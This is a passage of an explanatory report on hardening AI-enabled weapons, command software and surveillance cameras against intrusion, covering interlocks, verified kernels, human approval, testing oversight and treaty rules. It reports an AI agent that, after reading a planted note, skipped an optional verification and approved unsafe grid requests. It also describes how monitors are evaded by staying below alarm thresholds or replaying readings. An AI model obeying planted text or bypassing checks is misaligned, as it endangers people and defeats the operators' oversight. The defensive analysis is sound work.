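Network separation fails when it is the owner's only safeguard. Matt Brown, the researcher who took apart a number-plate reader, told Scientific American that closed camera networks are secured almost as if no intruder will get in, so the cameras inside may not require a password. The AI attackers' ten failures on a segmented network suggest that barriers within the network help. But those barriers also make it slower to combine data, which is the purpose of command software.

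### Checking the data against independent evidence

A system can keep an intruder's false data from causing harm by comparing it with evidence the intruder doesn't control. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested this in a simulated power grid. An AI agent or another program asks to let solar installations feed in more electricity, which may push the voltage above its safe limit. A checking program predicts the voltage and approves or refuses the request. The attacker falsifies the data the solar installations report.

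| How the checking program works | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the same data as the requester and tests it for errors | 95% | 3% |
| Also asks the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
| Uses the same data but adds a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Also uses four independent electricity meters and a small trial of the change | 3% | 22% |

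Checking the same source a second time gave almost no protection, because the attacker repeated the false answer. With independent meters, the system refused 22 per cent of safe requests. That rate would probably be lower in everyday use, because Xia deliberately tested requests close to the limit.

The meters also had to be able to override the other data. When Xia combined their readings with the false data in a single estimate, the program approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests. A version that let the meter readings override the estimate approved 8 per cent when tuned to refuse safe requests at a similar rate. An anti-drone gun may have the same weakness if its camera can only lower the confidence score of a radar track. A camera that can block the shot gives better protection, although it may also block good shots in fog.

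An attacker who knows how the check works can get past it more often. Xia's program at first predicted the voltage rise from the solar installations' own reports, and an attack on those reports got 87 per cent of unsafe requests past the meters. After Xia stopped the program from relying on the reports, attacks designed for this check still succeeded 20 per cent of the time.

### Watching for abnormal behaviour

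A monitoring program can compare each sensor reading *y* with a predicted value *ŷ* and raise an alarm when the difference |*y* − *ŷ*| exceeds a threshold *τ*. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of resilience in cyber-physical systems, notes that an attacker who knows the system well can keep the difference below *τ*. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms from gusts of wind and worn parts, and a crew that gets one every hour may start to ignore the alarms.

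Stuxnet evaded monitoring by recording 21 seconds of normal centrifuge readings and replaying them to the operators while it drove the machines to destructive speeds. Bulusu argues that only a monitor measuring the machines directly, for example by their vibration, could have detected the difference.

Antivirus programs are vulnerable because they run on the computer that the intruder may control. *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity* (2026) proposes separate hardware that monitors the main processor and compares its behavior with a validated model. The hardware checks each output before releasing it, so it can stop malicious commands from taking effect.

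Such a monitor should catch altered code, but it would probably miss a backdoor in a model's weights or a printed pattern that fools a camera, because both produce wrong outputs without changing the code. Holding back outputs also takes time, and Liu and colleagues list the conflict between thorough checking and real-time control as an open problem for robots.

### Interlocks on separate hardware

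An interlock blocks a dangerous action no matter who ordered it, so it doesn't have to detect an attack. Bulusu describes a design called Simplex, in which a complex controller operates the vehicle and a much simpler one, running on isolated hardware, checks its commands. If a command would flip a drone or take it out of its permitted area, the simpler controller blocks the command and takes over.

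On the base's gun, a separate circuit could measure the turret's angle with its own sensor and cut power to the trigger whenever the barrel points at the barracks or the landing corridor. Even an intruder who controlled the gun's main computer couldn't fire in those directions. But the circuit can't distinguish a helicopter from a drone, so it wouldn't protect a helicopter outside the corridor, and it could stop the crew from shooting a hostile drone inside the corridor.

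*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) calculates what share of a drone flight computer's failures a safety monitor must catch. It assumes that the computer fails once in 10,000 hours and that the design may allow only one hazardous failure in 10 million hours. The monitor must then catch more than 99.91 per cent of the failures. If the computer failed only once in a million hours, 91 per cent would be enough. These figures apply to random faults, whereas an attacker would look for failures that the monitor misses.

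Attackers can also target the interlock. In 2017, malware called Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and nobody was hurt. If the malware had disabled them without causing a shutdown, staff would not have known that the plant had lost an important protection. Those controllers accepted changes over a network. An interlock that people can change only by hand keeps out remote intruders, but an army with 500 guns would have to send a technician to each one whenever the rules changed.

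### Limits on shots, time and area

A limit on the number of shots caps the damage even if every other safeguard fails. If each gun can fire only ten bursts before someone re-arms it, 50 compromised guns can fire at most 500 bursts. A time limit switches the weapon off after a set period, and an area limit prevents it from attacking outside a set zone.

These limits differ in how easily an attacker can defeat them. A shot limit needs only a counter, which can run on the interlock's own hardware. A time limit needs a clock, preferably inside the weapon, because a false satellite signal can carry a false time. An area limit is the weakest because it depends on the weapon's position, which spoofing can falsify.

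An enemy could exploit the limits by sending cheap decoys until the gun reaches its limit, then sending armed drones. The crew therefore needs a quick way to reset the counter. A button on the gun is safer than a reset function in the command software, because an intruder in that software might be able to use the function too.

### The HACMS helicopter

Interlocks and partitions only help if an intruder can't get around them. Formal verification offers unusually strong evidence that an intruder can't, because it provides a computer-checked mathematical proof that the software behaves as its specification requires. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme on military vehicles including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself.

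In 2013 a red team, testers who attack a system with its owner's permission, compromised the original helicopter. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that they could have crashed it or flown it anywhere. Engineers then rebuilt the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the flight computer, to run its software on seL4, a verified kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can access). The kernel kept the camera software, which probably had flaws, in a separate partition from the security-critical code.

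Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the red team had the source code and documentation and took part in design meetings. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the team attacked the rebuilt helicopter for six weeks without success. DARPA then gave the team full administrator rights in the camera partition, but the team couldn't break out to reach the flight controls. The team failed again during a flight, and the two test pilots on board noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

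These accounts come from people who ran or worked on the programme, but the red team's failure is more convincing because the team had far more help than most real attackers get. The method was also practical for an existing aircraft, because Boeing's own engineers did most of the work and could leave the less critical software unverified in its partition.

### What a proof leaves out

The seL4 proofs show that one program can't read or change another's data unless the system's rules allow it. HACMS researchers also proved that their vehicles were protected against malformed or unauthenticated messages and would act on any authenticated message they received. That last guarantee would be valuable for an abort order, but it doesn't help if jamming keeps the order from arriving.

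seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted. The hardware must work correctly and nobody may have tampered with it. The proofs also don't cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code, or information that leaks through the timing of operations. Nor was there a single proof for the whole helicopter, since the link between the proofs and the overall security analysis remained informal.

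A proof also can't show that sensor data is true. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the Little Bird's camera could lock on to a place on the ground, calculate its coordinates and guide the helicopter to circle it. An intruder confined to the camera partition could therefore send false coordinates. The mission computer checked the camera's data, but false coordinates might have passed if they were plausible.

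Image recognition is harder still to verify, because a proof that the model is correct needs an exact specification to check it against. Engineers can specify which program may write to which part of memory, but nobody has specified exactly what a tank looks like from every angle.

The US Army has since applied formal methods to the MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025), in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, report that even a red team that had hacked the vehicle couldn't make it do anything its operator hadn't approved. They cite a DARPA estimate that broad use of such methods could eliminate 80 to 90 per cent of the military's cyber vulnerabilities, though DARPA developed many of the tools. They also warn that attackers can exploit AI models in new ways by corrupting data.

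In June 2025, DARPA announced that the Air Force would next use these tools on the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone (*Accelerating cyber resilience*, 2025). MeriTalk reports that the project will last about 24 months and that DARPA is offering to fund red-team tests before and after such upgrades. Comparing the results could show how much the tools improve the security of a weapon already in service. In August 2026, Proofcraft, a company that works on seL4, completed the kernel's security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors (Proofcraft, 2026).

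### When human approval helps

Requiring a person to approve each shot prevents harm only if that person has time to check the target, information the attacker doesn't control, and the authority to refuse. A crew that must judge twenty incoming drones in a minute has three seconds for each. The agencies' guidance on industrial AI warns that when AI directly controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

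Independent information is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. An operator who doubts a label and clicks on it for more detail may just be querying the same compromised source, as Xia's program did when it queried the compromised solar installations again. Adding a second approver doesn't help much if both approvers look at the same screen. A call to the control tower or a separate camera would provide new evidence, of the kind the Patriot crew lacked when it shot down the Tornado.

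An operator's authority to refuse depends on training and on what happens to people who use it. Stanislav Petrov was able to report a malfunction instead of an attack. But an operator who expects to be punished for letting a drone through, and not for a mistaken shot, has good reason to approve every shot. Automation bias also makes operators more likely to approve.

Suppose an operator has enough time in 80 per cent of cases, independent information in 50 per cent and real freedom to refuse in 90 per cent, and notices the error in 80 per cent of the cases where all three hold. If the first three conditions are independent of each other, the operator stops about 29 per cent of false targets. A better camera that provided independent information in 90 per cent of cases would raise that to about 52 per cent, but an attacker who waits for thick fog might still reduce it to almost nothing.

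Approval also has to be compulsory. In another of Xia's tests, AI agents could choose whether to consult the independent meters. They usually did, but after reading a planted note saying that verification wasn't required, one model approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. A check that the agents couldn't bypass blocked both. A forged message from headquarters might similarly persuade a tired crew to skip a check. A gun's firing circuit should therefore require someone to press a button, which an intruder can't do through software.

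### Abort, recall and self-deactivation

Once a weapon is on its way, the owner may still be able to abort the attack or recall the weapon, but there is little time. If an operator takes four seconds to notice a bus and send the order, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about another 110 metres. Recall is also risky, because the drone comes back armed and an enemy might follow it to its crew.

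Designers have to decide what the weapon does when it receives no signal. If it stops only when it receives a stop order, a jammer can keep it going by blocking the order. If it continues only while it receives a regular permission signal, a jammer will stop it, which protects bystanders but lets the enemy disable every drone in range that uses this design. Few armies would accept that for attack drones at a heavily jammed front. The permission signal suits an anti-drone gun better, since a short cable can carry it. A trigger that the operator must hold down to keep the gun firing works this way.

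An attacker could also exploit the abort channel, either by forging stop orders or by using a flaw in the program that reads them to get into the weapon. DARPA attributes a significant share of successful hacks to faulty parsers, the routines that convert incoming data into a form a program can use. An abort receiver is therefore safer if it accepts only one short, authenticated message and has no connection to steering or target selection. It should also have its own key, so that someone who steals that key can stop the weapon but not direct it.

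A weapon can deactivate itself without a communications link. An international protocol on landmines, amended in 1996, requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and 10 per cent of mines do not destroy themselves, the backup may fail at most once in 100 times.

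A dying battery is a good backup because it needs no software that an attacker could alter. A drone could disarm its fuse when its power runs out or its mission time ends. This helps when a drone gets lost or lands without exploding, but not when it reaches the wrong people within its permitted time.

### When stopping is dangerous

Bulusu notes that medical devices are often designed to shut down as a precaution, even if this means false alarms. The base's gun can't always stop as readily. The table gives possible compromises for it and two other systems.

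| System | Risk if it stops when in doubt | Risk if it carries on | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone | Misses a real target | Hits bystanders or friendly troops | Disarm the warhead and come down in an area chosen before launch |
| Anti-drone gun | Lets drones reach the base | Hits a friendly aircraft | Let the crew aim by eye, with the interlock still on |
| Camera watchlist | Leaves guards without alerts | Sends guards after the wrong person | Have guards confirm each alert on live video or in person |

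An attacker who learns that doubtful data stops the gun can trigger a stop deliberately, for example by feeding it contradictory radar tracks just before a drone attack. A safeguard against wrong shots would then help the drones get through. The agencies' guidance recommends that AI-enabled processes be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Switching to either is better than shutting the gun down, but the crew will shoot more slowly and has to keep practising.

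### Storing less surveillance data

A camera network's owner can limit the harm from a breach by collecting and keeping less video, because an intruder can't steal a recording that no longer exists. Security researcher Paul Marrapese told Scientific American that people who break into cameras can often view earlier footage as well as live video. If the system keeps video for *R* days and the intruder has access for *D* days, the intruder can see about *R* + *D* days of activity. Ten days of access would therefore expose about 100 days of activity if the system stores video for 90 days, but only about 12 if it stores video for two. Those 12 days may be enough to reveal a guard's daily commute but not a monthly routine.

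Deleting footage quickly doesn't help much against an intruder who keeps access for a long time. Israel reportedly had access to Tehran's traffic cameras for years, long enough to build its own archive. Quick deletion also doesn't prevent an enemy from using live video to see where a missile has landed. Collecting less can help in both cases. For example, the base could point its cameras away from the barracks entrance, or turn off face recognition where guards don't need it.

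Investigators have good reasons to keep more recordings. Victims may report a crime weeks later, and detectives who identify a suspect's car may need to know where it went during the previous month. Old footage can also clear an innocent person. Nobody can tell in advance which recordings will matter, so deleting nearly everything will sometimes destroy evidence.

New Hampshire law requires police to erase records from number-plate readers within three minutes unless, for example, a record leads to an arrest or matches a wanted vehicle. Officers can still find a car that is already on a list, but they can't reconstruct the past movements of a car that becomes important later.

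Each camera can encrypt its recordings with a public key, while an office outside the camera network holds the private key that decrypts them. Investigators can request particular recordings, and an intruder in the camera network can watch live video but can't read the archive. However, investigators can no longer search the whole archive quickly with AI, and losing the private key would mean losing the evidence.

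## Who tests these systems, and what do the rules require?

Militaries and their suppliers do nearly all the security testing of weapons, and they publish little about it. The United States probably publishes more than any other country, because Congress has its own auditors and requires a yearly report from the Pentagon's test office. International rules leave testing to each state.

### What testers found before 2018

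In October 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a review of tests from 2012 to 2017. Testers had found mission-threatening flaws in nearly all the major weapons they tested during development. One two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

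The crews often didn't notice the testers' intrusions. In one test, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but nobody reacted because it always showed red. In another, operators saw their system crash but didn't suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal for it. Repairs were also slow. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment.

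The testers typically had days or weeks and weren't allowed to test parts of the systems, whereas a hostile state can study a captured weapon for years. Some officials still dismissed the results as unrealistic. The GAO didn't name the weapons, so outsiders can't check whether anyone has repaired them since. The figures are also weak evidence about weapons designed later.

American security testing usually has two stages. First, testers work openly with the system's engineers to look for flaws. Later, a red team plays the enemy while a military unit tries to carry out a mission with the system. An army learns more about physical harm from the second stage, because it can see whether the crew notices the intrusion and what they do next.

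### Fewer people to check the tests

According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), contractors and the government test a design during development, and the armed services then carry out operational tests to show how the weapon performs in realistic conditions. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approves the operational test plans for major programmes and monitors the testing.

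In May 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. The officers who assess weapons had to take on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. They told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach soldiers with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

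The officers had another worry. The Pentagon has a faster buying route called the "middle tier of acquisition", and they thought the armed services could use it to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. (Live-fire tests examine how well a weapon survives attack and how much damage it does.)

The GAO's summary doesn't identify a weapon that went into service with a flaw because of the cuts, and officers who lost colleagues to the cuts have reason to stress the danger. But the staffing numbers support their concern. Even if all 46 people did nothing but assess programmes, each would have nearly four, and a single programme may combine radar, software and several kinds of missile.

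DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the same period as one of "resetting priorities", and its introduction doesn't mention the cuts. The office wants to find security flaws earlier, when they cost less to fix, and to draw on data from contractors' tests and from early use by soldiers. It also wants more simulation because test ranges can't reproduce every kind of battle, but it says testers must keep comparing simulations with physical tests.

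Looking for flaws early makes sense for the same reasons that threat modelling does. Relying on contractors' data is riskier because a contractor, though it knows its product best, loses money if the tests go badly. Simulations include only the attacks that someone thought to program.

There is a serious argument that less oversight would get weapons into use sooner, since a delayed weapon protects nobody until it arrives. The GAO reported in 2025 that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to reduce test oversight as part of a plan to field weapons faster.

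However, GAO doubts that testing causes most of the delay. It says programmes start with unrealistic plans, and testing reveals the problem. It recommends involving testers from the start and testing repeatedly as the design changes. The Pentagon's policies for the two buying routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly with five, and rejected one.

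### The Army's NGC2 memo

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new command software. In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by the defence company Anduril a contract worth nearly $100 million to build a prototype for one division. The team includes the data company Palantir.

On September 5, 2025, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk" because an enemy could probably gain lasting access to it without anyone noticing. Breaking Defense and Reuters reported the memo a month later. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or job, and the Army couldn't see what users were doing. One application from an outside supplier had 25 serious flaws in its code. Three others each had more than 200 possible flaws that still had to be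 assessed.

Because of these weaknesses, one stolen login could expose the whole shared picture, and investigators would have no record of what the intruder did. The memo didn't report any intrusion.

Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of the normal process of finding and fixing problems. These statements are all compatible with the memo, since a prototype can change a lot in a month and the flaws counted in the memo were in applications running on the system. But Palantir's answer doesn't address the complaint about access, because software with no coding errors can still show everything to everyone if its owner sets it up that way.

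By August 2026 the Army had reported that it was scanning NGC2 continuously and that the system had automatically quarantined one suspicious application. If so, the Army has addressed at least part of the memo's complaint about unchecked code, but one quarantined application doesn't show whether the scanner missed others.

Outsiders can compare the reported memo with the later statements. They can also check DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2025, which has no separate entry for NGC2 among the Army's programmes, although it has one for an older command system, the Command Post Computing Environment. The omission isn't very suspicious, because the fiscal year ended in the same month as the memo, when NGC2 was still a prototype. An entry in the next report would be a better sign that independent testers are examining NGC2.

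Outsiders can't get the more important facts. They can't read the code or the access logs, and the public statements don't show whether the quarantined application was malicious or just badly written, or whether a red team has attacked the current version while soldiers were using it. Such a test would be the best evidence that the repairs work. Even the memo became public only because the press obtained it.

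### Testing in Britain and Ukraine

Until 2023, security specialists in the British Ministry of Defence approved a system's security before it went into service, a process called accreditation. The ministry has since been replacing this with a policy called Secure by Design, which requires each programme's leaders to manage its cyber risks for as long as the system is in use. The new policy suits drones and command software better, because a single approval soon goes out of date when software changes every few weeks. Its weakness is that someone under pressure to deliver on time also judges whether the risk is acceptable. Britain has no public counterpart to DOT&E's annual report, so it is hard to tell how well the policy works.

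Ukraine can test weapons in combat, and in July 2025 its state defence technology organisation, Brave1, began inviting foreign companies to send weapons for trials by Ukrainian troops. A drone that gets through Russian jamming at the front has passed a harder test than most ranges can provide. But these trials mainly test radio links and navigation, and reveal little about the security of the supplier's update server. When a drone disappears, its makers may never learn whether the cause was spoofing, a fault or rifle fire.

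### Rules for weapons

| Rule | Does it require a threat model? | Does it require a test? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Not by name, but testers have to assume an adversary | Yes | The Pentagon |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | No | No, only a legal judgement | Each state, for its own weapons |
| UN guiding principles of 2019 | No, though they call for risk assessments | No | Nobody |
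| Experts' draft for a UN instrument, December 2025 | No | No, but it recommends testing | Nobody |

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon's 2023 directive (number 3000.09), requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, and more testing after significant changes to a weapon. Designers must also include cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that an outsider's interference could do. The tests require a threat model, though the directive doesn't use that term, because testers must first decide what the adversary can do.

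The Pentagon enforces the directive itself. Senior officials review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Congress can ask questions and withhold money, but no outside regulator can stop a weapon that has failed its tests. The cuts at DOT&E therefore weaken the directive even if its text stays the same. The update ordered in June 2026 may also change the text, so anyone relying on the 2023 version should check for a newer one.

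Article 36 of a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined this treaty, but its own policy requires legal reviews. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and no international body can demand to see the result.

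Article 36 doesn't mention testing, but a proper review depends on it, because without test results a lawyer can hardly judge whether an autonomous weapon can tell soldiers from civilians. It is less clear whether a review must also cover hacking. Reviewers usually consider a weapon's normal or expected use rather than every possible use, and a state could argue that a hijacking isn't normal use. That argument is weaker for a drone whose navigation the enemy spoofs every day, because interference there is expected.

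The scope of a review may also soon grow. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) compares this with earlier drafts, which required the components to be functionally integrated. Under the older wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the system, because the battery can fire without it.

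The new wording depends on what the combination can do. EJIL: Talk! argues that the wording, read literally, could make a sensor part of a weapon system merely because its data may feed into targeting, and the sensor might then need an Article 36 review. It is unclear whether the experts intended this. It would make sense for security, because if a camera network can supply an autonomous gun with targets, an intruder in the cameras can influence the gun, and a review of the gun alone would miss that path. But in a large network the combination can change from hour to hour, so a state might not know in advance what it has to review.

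### What the UN texts say about hacking

According to HCSS (2025), from a Dutch think tank, the same group of experts affirmed ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019, when the parties to the weapons convention under which it meets endorsed them all. Under one principle, states that develop or acquire new weapons based on these technologies should consider physical security and suitable safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". Under another, risk assessment should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying any such weapon. Neither is binding, and a state can claim to have considered cybersecurity without showing anyone what it did.

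The main draft later stopped mentioning hacking. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which the experts revised further before their final report, doesn't mention hacking, spoofing or cybersecurity. It says states should conduct legal reviews, test weapons in realistic simulations and review changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that some participants wanted to restore earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

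Several of the draft's measures would still help against an intruder. The draft says states should limit a weapon's types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, which would cap the damage from a hijacked weapon if separate hardware enforced the limits. But these measures were evidently meant for a machine that goes wrong by itself. The draft covers preventing "the system" from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, for instance through machine learning, but does not mention an outsider changing it.

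The measure on stopping a weapon has a similar gap. States should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A drone without a radio could therefore meet this standard with a battery that runs down, even though nobody could call it off if it were heading for a bus.

A stricter provision of the draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects can't be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. A commander who knew that an enemy could redirect a weapon might break this rule by launching it, but this is an inference from the wording, and states would probably dispute it.

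### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the experts adopted their report on September 4, 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting later that month, records members' differing views of the report. The group's Dutch chair called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Austria said that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that the text had lost important paragraphs. Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions.

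The convention's review conference in November had to decide whether to turn these elements into a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night. Most members had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on November 21, they were discussing a text that would have had them "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, so the account comes from a disappointed participant in the debate.

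JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) confirms that the experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. A campaign group counted 98 of the 128 members as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the compromise a significant step forward.

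The treaty's content matters more for security than its delay. A treaty based on the December draft would have required much of states on human judgement but little on keeping intruders out of weapons. The experts' new mandate gives them time to restore the 2019 principle and make it specific, perhaps by requiring states to test a weapon against hacking and spoofing before they use it. Checking compliance would still be hard, because no army will let a rival inspect its code.

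Buyers can impose such requirements sooner than a treaty can, because they don't need other countries' consent. An army can refuse to pay for a gun until an independent red team has attacked it. A programme of side events published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on military purchasing, the stage at which states carry out legal reviews and decide how people will control a weapon.

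### Rules for surveillance

Civilian surveillance has stricter rules than weapons do, at least in the European Union.

| Rule | Does it require a threat model? | Does it require a test? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | In effect, through risk management | Yes | National regulators |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | In effect, through a security risk assessment | Yes, regularly | National regulators |
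| US federal information security law | In effect, through risk assessments | Yes, at least once a year | The agencies, their inspectors general and the White House budget office |
| California's law on number-plate readers | No, only "reasonable" security | No | Courts, if someone harmed sues |

The AI Act is unusually specific about attacks. Makers of high-risk systems, which include most software that identifies people at a distance by their faces, must protect those systems against outsiders who try to change how they behave. Where appropriate, the protections must cover poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The Act also bars users from acting on a face match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although governments can exempt the police. The second check adds little if both people rely on the same altered watchlist.

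Some dangerous systems may fall outside the high-risk category because they identify cars or objects rather than people's bodies. Examples are number-plate readers and gun detectors like the one at Kenwood High School, yet an error by either can bring armed police. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

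The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products in general, including cameras that contain no AI. A manufacturer has to assess the product's security risks, test it regularly and repair flaws during a support period. Most of these duties apply from December 2027. Neither law requires a city to replace the old cameras already on its streets, which may be the easiest to hack.

The United States has no comparable law for all surveillance cameras. Federal agencies must assess and test their own systems. Local police who use the FBI's criminal databases must follow the FBI's security policy and accept audits, but that policy protects the FBI's data and may not cover a street camera with no connection to it. Congress has also barred federal agencies from buying cameras from certain Chinese companies, including Hikvision and Dahua, but the ban doesn't require anyone to test the replacements.

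Military systems are mostly exempt from civilian rules in the EU and the United States. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, military and intelligence systems follow separate security rules, which the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies largely oversee themselves. The law may therefore require face recognition software to resist adversarial examples when a city uses it, but not when an army uses it to monitor a base.

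The Cyber Resilience Act has a narrower exemption, which covers products made or modified exclusively for defence or national security. An ordinary street camera remains subject to the law even when an army buys it, because its manufacturer sells the same model to shops and schools.
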